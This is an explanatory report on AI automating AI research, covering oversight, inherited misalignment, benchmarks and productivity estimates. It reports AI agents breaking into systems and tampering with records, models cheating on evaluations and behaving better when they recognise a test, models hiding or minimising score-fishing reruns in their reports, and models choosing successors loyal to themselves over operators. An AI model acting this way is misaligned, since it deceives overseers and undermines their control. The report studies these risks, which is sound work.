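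| View | Size of the speed-up | How long it lasts | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sharp change in risk | Several-fold or more | Long enough to bring several dangerous abilities before society can respond | Defences face longer physical and legal delays than threats do |
| Christiano's slow takeoff | Possibly very large in the end | It builds up over years | Earlier systems have visible effects, and people act on the warning |
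| AI as a normal technology | Possibly large inside the laboratory | It matters less, because adoption takes decades | The obstacles to using AI well also limit the harm it can do |

The tenfold speed-up in Chan and colleagues' forecast depends on the assumptions described earlier, and they list reasons why even a speed-up that large might do less harm. AI could become superhuman in a few fields, such as mathematics and cyber operations, long before it did so generally, which would give society more time. Experiments, regulation and supply chains for special materials could slow the new technologies, and AI could also speed up safety research. They argue for acting now because the harm could be severe, though they don't regard it as certain.

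### What AI researchers expect

In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers about these possibilities in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies and four had done so before. Nine came from universities, three from other companies and two from non-profits. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes and had 14 core questions on how AI might automate AI research, what companies would do with such systems, and what the risks and remedies were.

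Twenty of the study's 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Eighteen said it would make other AI risks worse, and one participant said it "just speeds up other threat models." Seventeen feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. Only six raised the concentration of power, although the study's summary lists it among the most frequent concerns.

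These figures can't represent the whole profession. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only 25, about one in seven, took part. Ten of them came through recommendations or through contacts from a training programme for AI safety researchers, which also funded the study. People who worry about the subject were probably more willing to spend an hour on it.

The results also give little support to the idea that danger begins at a threshold. The interviewers asked about any AI systems that "meaningfully contribute" to the development of frontier models, a definition that today's systems already meet. Of the 25 interviewees, 16 gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth and 20 saw a severe risk, so at least 11 did both. Only two clearly rejected the possibility of recursive self-improvement. One researcher at a frontier company objected to treating it as something that will suddenly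 begin one day, because he thought it looked much more gradual.

The clearest division was between companies and universities. Most researchers at frontier companies expected steady improvement to lead fairly directly to automated AI research, while academics more often expected fundamental obstacles. All the company researchers said they discussed the subject regularly at work. One academic said raising it at a university could get you "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

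Each group had an explanation for the other's view. Some company researchers said they had watched one sceptical prediction after another fail. Sceptics replied that believers tend to join these companies, which also need to impress investors. Both explanations are plausible, but neither shows who is right about the technology.

The researchers also disagreed about whether companies would release their most capable systems to the public. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models that could do AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected a public release. The others thought it would depend on the company or on government intervention. Twelve interviewees said companies might withhold such models to stay ahead of competitors, and ten said they might do so to save scarce computing power for their own research. Ten said the need for revenue and investment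 might lead companies to release the models.

If companies withhold their AI systems from release, outsiders will lose the chance to learn from the systems' milder failures, even if progress is slow. The interviewees disagreed about whether to set fixed limits on automated research, but almost all wanted companies to be more open about it.

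## What happens to oversight when AI systems build their successors

Automation could leave even AI companies' own staff seeing less of what their models do, whether or not AI progress speeds up. People may check a smaller share of the work and lose the skill to check it. A flaw in one model may pass to the next through training data, code or the tests used to decide what to keep. A misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, might also shape its successor on purpose. Experiments, mostly on small models, have shown that flaws can pass from one model to another, but there is much less evidence of deliberate shaping.

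### Less checking and less practice

In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer at Anthropic added about eight times as much code per day as in 2024, because Claude was writing most of it. Anthropic says that human code review has become a bottleneck. If its engineers read every line in 2024 and can't read any faster now, they can read only one line in eight. An automated Claude reviewer also checks proposed changes for defects before they are merged.

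People learn to check code largely by writing it. One Anthropic employee had not written any code for about five months. Another said that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." Two remarks are too little evidence to measure a loss of skill, and an experienced engineer can probably stop writing code for five months and still read it well. The greater loss may come later, when a company hires people who have never written code. Chan and colleagues warn that people could lose the opportunity and the expertise to find problems.

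The usual signs of progress would not reveal weaker oversight. Anthropic's staff have corrected Claude, or taken over from it, less and less often for a year. This could be because Claude's work has improved or because people are checking it less closely. The company's figures for successful coding sessions can't fully separate the two explanations, because another Claude model judges which sessions succeeded.

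Developers also use AI models to monitor other models. The monitor reads an agent's actions and its chain of thought, the text in which the agent reasons before it acts. Several of the properties that make this possible are weakening, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute's fuller account, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the researchers anticipated.

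OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that training on data from other models can make a model better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought. OpenAI calls this ability an imperfect proxy for how hard a model is to monitor, but the finding suggests that a model could be harder to monitor if its predecessor wrote its training data.

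Oversight has already failed in practice. Chan and colleagues recount an incident, which investigators described in August 2026, in which OpenAI agents acted outside their task, broke into another company's systems and tried to tamper with the record of their actions.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that data written by a model can carry one of the model's traits even when its content is unrelated to that trait. They called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes and repeats the procedure. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers. They then fine-tune a "student", a copy of the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining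 answers. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it often names cats.

Cloud and colleagues attributed this to the teacher and student starting with the same weights. Imitating any of the teacher's output moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, which also transfers the love of cats. Part of the signal lies in how often each number appears. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies. This kept 40% to 92% of the effect in the small Pythia models they tested, but only 5% to 36% in the OLMo family. A person reading the lists one by one would find nothing wrong.

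The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues trained one student to prefer wolves under a standing instruction that called it ChatGPT. It mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under that instruction, but in only 0.9% when the instruction called it Qwen. The effect depended on the training method too. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less compute, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. The preference transferred best when this set was neither very small nor very large, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

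Tang and colleagues dispute that last finding because they observed the effect when they trained all 160 million weights of a model. They also found a much weaker effect when the teacher and student were different models. They compared each student with control students whose teacher lacked the preference.

| Teacher and student | Runs in which the student's preference exceeded every control's | Median rise in those runs |
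|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Some models seem not to be susceptible to subliminal learning. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the original result but found no effect in Ministral, and Nief and colleagues found none in Llama 3.1.

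A successor trained from scratch has new starting weights, so hidden traits of this kind should pass to it only weakly. The risk is higher when a company trains one version of a base model on data from another version, as DeepSeek did with R1. Checking that the data were correct would not have removed a hidden trait.

### How much misalignment a student inherits

Traits more serious than a fondness for cats can also pass from teacher to student. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, fine-tuned teacher models on harmful answers to one kind of request, such as medical advice, which made them misaligned. The students started as the original, well-behaved model and trained on harmless requests. When the teacher wrote the answers to general requests, another AI model removed any that were misaligned. The researchers then measured how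 often each student gave coherent but unsafe, untruthful or unhelpful answers. For Llama 3.1, the rate was 83.3% in the teachers and 6.7% in the original model.

| How the student learned | After general requests | After mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| It copied the teacher's answers | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| It matched the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word | 71.5% | 31.8% |
| It wrote its own answers, and the teacher scored them | 67.2% | 24.5% |

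In the last row, the student trained on none of the teacher's text. Filtering out the student's own misaligned answers during training made little difference. A company can't make this kind of training safe just by inspecting the text, because the misalignment passes through the scores. Llama 3.1 also inherited misalignment here, although it had shown no sign of learning preferences from numbers, so a model unaffected by one kind of transfer may still be affected by another.

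The students always ended up less misaligned than their teachers. The student that copied answers to general requests inherited about two-thirds of its teacher's extra misalignment. If every generation passed on two-thirds and added none of its own, less than a third would remain after three generations. If every generation also added one unit of misalignment, the total would level off at three units. It would keep growing only if each generation passed on at least as much as it had received, or added more than the one before.

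Anthropic worries that today's rare cases of misalignment could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and harder to understand. The experiment by Askin and colleagues covers only one handover between small models, so it can't rule this out. But it suggests that copying alone would not make a flaw compound, and that something would have to amplify it. A biased evaluator could do so if it selected training data that shared its bias, and the model trained on that data became the next evaluator.

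### Agents that change themselves

An agent's notes, tools and working methods also carry over from one version to the next. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) measured how changes to these, and to the model itself, affected safety. All the tested models that had trained themselves with Absolute Zero, the method in which a model sets itself programming exercises, gave fewer safe answers to harmful requests afterwards. In a run of 200 training steps the decline was gradual, and it occurred even though the exercises contained nothing explicitly harmful.

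Other changes did not alter the model's weights. One coding agent worked on software problems for three rounds and wrote down strategies for later use. Another system searched for the best sequence of steps for solving programming tasks and settled on a seemingly harmless one, producing three answers and choosing one of them. However, the choosing step favoured detailed answers, and the most detailed answer to a request for malicious code was often the most dangerous. Shao and colleagues then tried simple fixes, telling the first agent to treat its notes only as a reference and the second to consider safety when choosing.

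| What changed | Harmful requests refused before | After | After the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes from earlier work | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Sequence of steps | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

Flaws also passed on through code. In each of 25 tests, an agent first had a harmless task, such as unpacking a file archive, for which it might write a tool. It then had a similar but riskier task, such as unpacking an archive built to overwrite system files. Across eight models, agents acted unsafely in an average of 65.5% of the tests, either because the tool had a weakness or because they used a sound tool carelessly.

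These experiments compare agents before and after a change, but they don't compare changes made by agents with changes made by people, who can also make a model less safe by training it only to score well on something else. The models are now old, and a careful developer would retest safety after each change. Still, the results show that an automated search for better performance can lower safety without anyone intending it, and that the cause may be hard to see in the finished system.

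### Shaping a successor on purpose

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes what a misaligned agent inside a company might do deliberately, in contrast to the accidents above. It could write training data that gives the next model dangerous goals, falsify the results of safety experiments, or fail to report harmful behaviour when it grades another model. The agent would not need to escape from anywhere, because these are all ordinary research tasks done dishonestly. These possibilities came out of an expert workshop, and the paper reports no such case.

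The closest experimental evidence is about what models say they would do. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) fine-tuned five models on short answers about what the word "I" means for a language model. In different versions, "I" meant the model's weights, the running process, the model family, the model's goal or its preferences. The training answers expressed no wishes or intentions. The study then asked each model to imagine that it had built a more capable successor and was about to retire, and to choose whether the successor would follow the human operator, obey the old model, or be trained as the old model's continuation.

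Without the special training, the models chose the operator 96% of the time. The versions that identified with their weights or running process did so about 85% of the time. Those that identified with their family, goal or preferences did so only 41% to 46% of the time, and most of their other answers made the successor a continuation of the old model. Hao and Ho argue that this is because a successor can share the old model's family, goal or preferences, but not its exact weights or running process.

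In another question, the model could change the mix of views about the self in its successor's training data. The fine-tuned versions gave their own view the largest share in 67% to 88% of answers. But the models without this fine-tuning also changed the mix in 67% of answers, though the task gave them no reason to, so the question itself may prompt some change.

All of these were multiple-choice questions about imaginary situations, and no model had tools or a real successor. The experiment shows that a little training about identity can change a model's stated choices, even if the training mentions no goals. It is unknown whether a model would act on such a choice. To succeed, it would also have to be able to give a successor particular aims, which human developers still can't do reliably.

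### Automated checking and safety research

AI can make oversight better as well as worse. Anthropic reviewed past incidents on claude.ai and found that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them before they reached users. Skilled engineers had written that code and missed those bugs. AI-built systems should therefore be compared with ordinary human-built ones, which also have flaws.

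This is a stronger argument for adding AI reviewers than for removing human ones. Suppose a person and an AI model each miss 20% of serious bugs. If their misses are independent, only 4% of those bugs get past both. If the company replaces the person with a second copy of the model, and both copies miss the same bugs, 20% get through. The problem is worse if the model also wrote the code, because whatever led it to make a mistake may also lead it to overlook the mistake.

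AI can also contribute to safety research, as in Anthropic's experiment on weak-to-strong supervision. Models can inherit alignment as well as misalignment from a teacher model. When Askin and colleagues gave misaligned students an aligned teacher, all three training methods brought the students close to the original model's level of safety, whereas misaligned teachers had passed on only part of their misalignment. The researchers suggest that the models' extensive earlier safety training may explain the difference. A company could use one well-tested model to repair later ones in this way, provided that someone can still tell which model is aligned.

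### When people can no longer judge the judge

Checking a smaller share of the work is not necessarily dangerous. If one change in a hundred contains a serious flaw, a random sample of 300 changes has a 95% chance of including at least one flawed change, whether the company makes ten thousand changes or a million. But the reviewers have to be able to recognise the flaw, and a larger sample won't help if they can't.

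A company could lose the ability to check its AI systems' work without noticing. While people still understand the work, they can test an AI reviewer by checking some of its decisions. Once they no longer understand it, the company can't tell who is wrong when a person and the reviewer disagree, and can only ask another AI. Reviews get faster and record fewer errors, just as they would if the work had improved.

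People would probably lose the ability to oversee AI development at different times for different kinds of work. A test can catch a broken program long after people have stopped understanding how it works, but no automatic test shows whether the argument for a model's safety is sound. Overall oversight might therefore weaken gradually while oversight of safety decisions fails quite suddenly.

Sampling could miss sabotage even while people still understand the work. If an agent hides one flaw among a million changes, a sample of 300 has about a one in 3,300 chance of including it. A model that recognises tests could also behave well whenever someone is checking.

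In one experiment, Shao and colleagues gave a simulated customer-service agent a memory of past cases and tested its safety every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. Shortly before, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn good ratings. This was a single simulation with ten test questions, but it shows how one event between two checks can make an agent with a good safety record much less safe.

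A company would face a similar danger if it replaced an old model with a new one everywhere on the same day. A flaw in the new model would then affect the writing, testing and review of code all at once. Keeping the old model as a reviewer would reduce this risk, although the old model might miss subtle mistakes made by a more capable one.

Clymer and colleagues recommend that developers not rely on AI systems to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust those systems. A developer could get such a reason by planting known flaws in the evidence and counting how many the AI reviewer finds. This works as long as people can create flaws as subtle as the ones that matter. Once they can't, the developer would be trusting the reviewer with hard problems because it had done well on easier ones.

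## Tests of whether AI systems can do AI research

The most direct test of how close AI is to building its own successor is to give it AI research tasks and mark the results. The best models now succeed about half the time on automatically markable tasks that take a person a week. But when Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work in November 2026, none completed any to the standard it expects of employees.

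### RE-Bench

METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published RE-Bench in November 2024. It was the first close comparison of AI agents with human experts on AI research. It has seven tasks, such as making a kernel faster or using small experiments to choose the settings for a much larger training run. Each task comes with computing power and a working but mediocre starting solution. Attempts are scored automatically, with 0 for the starting solution and 1 for a strong reference solution. METR had 61 experts make 71 eight-hour attempts. They improved on the starting solution in 82% of the attempts and matched or beat the reference in 24%.

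Whether the AI agents or the human experts scored higher depended on the time allowed. With two hours per task, the best agents of 2024 scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher. With 32 hours, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents tried ideas much faster, but the experts made better use of extra time.

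Those results are now out of date. METR has since made RE-Bench part of a larger set of tasks, and the newest models are well able to do work that takes an expert eight hours. RE-Bench also left out much of what researchers do, because people had already chosen the problems and decided how to score the solutions.

### PostTrainBench

To build a useful successor, an AI system would have to post-train it. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can post-train a model on their own. An agent gets a small base model, a target benchmark, ten hours on one high-end chip and internet access, but no training data or starter code. It must find or make the data, write the training program and submit a trained model, which the researchers then score on the benchmark. A full test has 28 runs, one for each pairing of four base models with seven benchmarks. An AI judge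 checks for cheating, and any run it flags gets the untrained model's score.

The human standard is the official version of each model, which the developer's staff post-trained. The overall score is a weighted average of all seven benchmarks, four of which appear here.

| | Overall | Function calling | School mathematics | Competition mathematics | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 7.5% | 1.5% | 20.4% | 1.7% | 1.3% |
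| Base model with examples in the prompt | 18.1% | 1.7% | 45.0% | 5.1% | 7.2% |
| Best agent (Claude Opus 4.6) | 23.2% | 75.9% | 41.0% | 5.0% | 7.8% |
| Official version | 51.1% | 85.0% | 87.0% | 29.2% | 70.2% |

The best agent tripled the base models' score, but this overstates the benefit of its training. Base models often fail only because they answer in the wrong format, and a few examples in the prompt raise their score to 18.1% without any training. The agent beat that score only because of its results on function calling, in which a model writes a command for another program. On the other six benchmarks combined, its training did slightly worse than the examples.

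Agents can still beat professionals at a narrow goal. One agent brought Google's Gemma model to 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's own version, though Google was building a general-purpose model and the agent had only one benchmark to improve. All the agents relied mainly on training models to imitate worked examples, and only the Claude agents also used reinforcement learning. PostTrainBench therefore measures competent use of known techniques, without the large clusters of chips and the many competing goals of real post-training.

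The scores date from March 2026, and the best one had more than doubled in about six months. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) reports that researchers have since raised scores by giving agents more structured ways of working. One such system, DataMaster, keeps an organised record of the data it has tried. RSI-Dojo itself generates large numbers of post-training tasks that a model can learn the skill from. Practice on these tasks could make agents better at a real part of AI research, but an agent that has practised on tasks like those in the test may also get a score that overstates its general research ability.

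### The time horizon

METR's time horizon measures how difficult a task an AI agent can do, which a score of 23.2% does not. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so the time horizon is not how long the model itself works.

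METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks. The geometric mean of their successful times becomes the length of the task. For example, speeding up a program that tests share-trading strategies takes about eight hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. The model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

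chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b).

Here, t is the time a human takes to do a task, h is the model's time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The fitting procedure finds the values of h and b that best match the model's successes and failures. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50% whatever the value of b. If h is 40 hours and b is 1, the model has an 80% chance of completing a 10-hour task, 50% for a 40-hour task and 20% for a 160-hour task. A company that needs 80% reliability could therefore use this model only for tasks of up to 10 hours.

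From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon is now doubling every 3.6 months. The faster doubling raises the horizon's yearly increase from roughly threefold to tenfold.

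A model with a one-week horizon cannot necessarily replace an employee for a week. The people whom METR times start with no knowledge of the project, so they resemble a new freelancer more than an experienced colleague. The tasks used to measure the horizon are also mostly self-contained, with a clear test of success. METR found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when it is checked automatically.

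The November update therefore included work that calls for judgement. In one task, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers found none of these evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

### Why the scores are getting harder to interpret

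A test can measure a model's limit only if it includes tasks the model fails, and METR's older set was running out of such tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, or from most of a working day to more than a working week. In May 2026 METR began warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

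Longer tasks fix this only if someone finds out how long people take to do them. If three experts each attempt 100 tasks of 40 hours, they need 12,000 hours, or about six years of full-time work for one person. METR already uses estimates instead of measured times for some tasks, more often for long ones. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, LessWrong contributor ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much such uncertainty matters. The doubling time, which measures the speed of progress, changed by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were much less certain. Taking account of people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error in the human times could make them too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

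Equal steps on METR's scale may not be equally hard, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A burst of apparent acceleration can come from this uneven difficulty rather than from the models. Some models may also have seen the answers. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* estimates that solutions to about a third of the tasks from HCAST, one of METR's main sources, appear in training data.

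Another problem is cheating, which for METR includes exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden strategy. In an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffolding. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored such attempts. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do, but counting them as failures could underestimate the model, since it might have been able to complete the tasks without cheating.

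In PostTrainBench, the best-performing agent, Claude Opus 4.6, was also the one the AI judge flagged most often for breaking the rules, in 12 of 84 runs. In one run, it copied test problems into its training data and renamed the functions, which made the copying harder to spot. GPT-5.1 Codex Max acknowledged a ban on using OpenAI's interface to generate data, then broke it several hours later, probably because the ban was no longer in its working memory. Rank and colleagues warn that their judge can miss violations.

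Even honest-looking results are doubtful if a model can recognise that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong author peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely changed the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1, which fell from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the results tentative.

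Anthropic's own audits also found signs of this. In 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the model's internal activity indicated that it was treating the situation as a test and that this affected a substantive choice. For three earlier models, the figure was 32% to 36%. Anthropic said little about how the choices changed, as cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. These audits tested conduct, but a model could also hold back in a test of ability. Unlike cheating, this would make its research score too low. Rank and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which models deliberately did poor machine-learning research without AI monitors noticing.

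### Research without a ready-made score

In a test described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent a post-training method as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. The models had no internet access. Fable 5 made no real improvement. After an adjustment for slower training, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human-designed method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques.

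Both models also kept repeating nearly identical training runs so that chance alone would eventually produce a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its final report, and GPT-5.6 Sol left its own reruns out of its report.

This comparison is harsh on the AI systems, because a published paper is a success picked from many human attempts, and Owen and Bye do not report how other researchers would have done with the same budget. But a lack of ideas was not the only obstacle, since GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 failed to match the paper's result even though their training data probably included the paper.

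Epoch AI also tried models on its staff's everyday work, including designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. Graders used the standards that apply to employees. In the October 2026 round of 11 tasks, the best models met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A score of 65% still meant a failed task, because someone would have had to find and correct the mistakes. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models it was testing.

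*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in November, and none met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. In the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

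The finding that no model passed any task is less absolute than it sounds, because Epoch AI had already dropped one task, making a basic chart, that Fable 5.1 usually did acceptably at the first try. If a trial removes the tasks AI has mastered, it will keep finding that AI fails the rest. The trial was also small and limited to one organisation, which does not build frontier models. But data from companies that do build them also show a gap between benchmark scores and performance on real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that, at 80% reliability, time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own internal work.

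### How far this leaves autonomous improvement

Automatically scored tests mainly measure how well AI carries out a change, which is only one step in autonomous improvement. Epoch AI has listed more than sixty kinds of task involved in AI research at a frontier company, and the published tests cover few of them.

A success rate of 50% can be enough when a machine can check the result, because the system can try again and keep what works. If attempts were independent, five of them would include at least one success 97% of the time. In practice the gain is smaller. On tasks close to GPT-5's time horizon, METR found that the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Still, retries make a fallible agent useful for work such as speeding up kernels.

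Models that mistake a faulty set-up for a discovery, or prefer their own work to better work, would carry those errors into the next system unless there were a reliable check. Weak judgement therefore limits autonomous improvement more than one would infer from an average score of 65% or 82%.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November 2026, reports that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. A company working this way can get a large benefit from agents that are good only at tasks whose results can be checked, because people can supply the judgement the agents lack. High test scores are therefore good evidence that agents can speed up human-directed improvement, though measuring the actual speed-up requires data from inside the companies.

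The remaining gap could also shrink quickly. Anthropic's leading model scored 65% in Epoch's October round and 82% in November, which is a large gain for one month if the two rounds are comparable. The last few requirements may be the hardest, so another gain of that size might not close the gap. METR's evaluation-design task is especially relevant because an AI system that could write a sound test of whether its successor was better could do some of the judging that people now do.

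## Measuring how much AI speeds up its own development

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their own work AI does. Most of these figures count activity, such as lines of code, hours of agent time or experiments run. Showing that research is going faster is harder, because nobody can observe how the same company would have done in the same year without AI. Every estimate of uplift, the factor by which AI tools multiply what a researcher or engineer produces, therefore also requires an estimate of what they would have produced without the tools.

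### Counting code

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's shared codebase, up from low single digits before the company introduced its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The amount of code merged per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024, then rose eightfold by the second quarter of 2026, which made human review a bottleneck.

The share of code written by AI is weak evidence of how much AI speeds up development. If engineers write 100 lines a day as before and AI adds another 900, the share is 90% even though AI has taken over none of the original work. Code per engineer is a better measure, but Anthropic calls its figure of an eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not the quality.

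Some of the extra code also does work that people would otherwise have left undone. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The supervising engineer estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic would probably never have assigned anyone to it, so the fixes made its service more reliable but didn't save four years of work. METR considers it difficult to infer any company's research productivity from its code output.

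### From eight times the code to twice the research

In July 2026 Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to make that translation. His model divides a researcher's work into coding and everything else, such as thinking, designing experiments and talking to colleagues. In its simplest form, which economists call a Cobb-Douglas function,

research output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1−β).

If AI multiplies the amount of code by M and the other work stays the same, the uplift is M^β, where β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa set β at one half, roughly the median answer from people he asked. With M = 8, the uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.83.

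The answer depends heavily on β, and Kwa is very unsure of its value. If researchers had spent a third of their time coding, the uplift would be exactly 2; if they had spent a quarter, it would be 1.7. The uplift is therefore more than twofold only if coding used to take up more than a third of their time.

Cobb-Douglas also makes a specific assumption about how easily extra code can make up for a lack of other work. Kwa tested alternatives by varying the elasticity of substitution, σ, this time between code and other work. A higher σ means that code can replace other work more easily.

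| σ | Gain in code per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

When σ is low, researchers spend less time coding and more on the work that limits their progress, so total code can rise eightfold only if AI has made each hour of coding far more productive. When σ is high, researchers code most of the day, so a much smaller gain per hour is enough. The differences in coding time and hourly productivity almost cancel out, which leaves the uplift close to 2.8 in every row.

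Kwa points out that this agreement is a coincidence, because the effects cancel best when code output has risen about 7.4-fold, which happens to be close to 8. If code output had risen 50-fold instead, the same equations would give an uplift of 3.7 with σ at 0.5 and 13.5 with σ at 2. The method would therefore give a much less precise estimate of uplift if code output kept growing quickly.

Kwa's other main variation allows for AI speeding up routine code more than code where mistakes have serious consequences. This lowers the uplift to between 2.33 and 2.66, and he settles on about 2.5.

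Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his conclusion. The calculation treats a line of AI-written code as equivalent to a line written before 2025, but AI may use more lines for the same job. In METR's 2025 trial of AI coding tools, ten developers added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when allowed to use AI. Adjusting for this with Kwa's rough central figure of 1.83 reduces Anthropic's eightfold increase to 4.4-fold, and the uplift to about 2.

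People also write code that hardly matters, because writing it now takes so little effort. Kwa's examples from METR include a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another. If AI code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and half of it contributes almost nothing, the amount of useful code increases 2.7-fold and the uplift is about 1.6. Researchers may also spend more time coding than is good for their research because working with agents is fun.

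Kwa replies that code per person rose from 2.5 to 8 times the old level in two quarters, and that AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period, so wordier code is unlikely to explain most of the rise. This answers the concern about length better than the concern about usefulness, since people have more reason to write unimportant code when it takes less effort. The calculation also errs in the other direction, because it assumes that AI helps only with code. If AI made the other work 1.3 times as productive, the basic estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. A twofold uplift at Anthropic by mid-2026 is plausible, but code output alone can't establish it.

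### Counting delegated work

A company can also estimate how much of its research AI leads. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic put Claude's share at 26% for August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, so Claude was closer to a project leader than a sole builder.

Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models, which can classify far more work than people have time to read. These ratings may overstate AI's contribution, since models favoured their own output in Epoch AI's tests. Anthropic's staff could check for this bias by rating a random sample of the work themselves.

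Even an accurate figure for the share of projects led by AI would not show how much work people had handed over. Suppose a company's researchers lead 100 projects, and AI agents then start 35 more that nobody else had time for. AI now leads 26% of the projects, but people still lead 100. If the company had instead handed 26 of its original 100 projects to agents, AI's share would be the same, but people would lead only 74.

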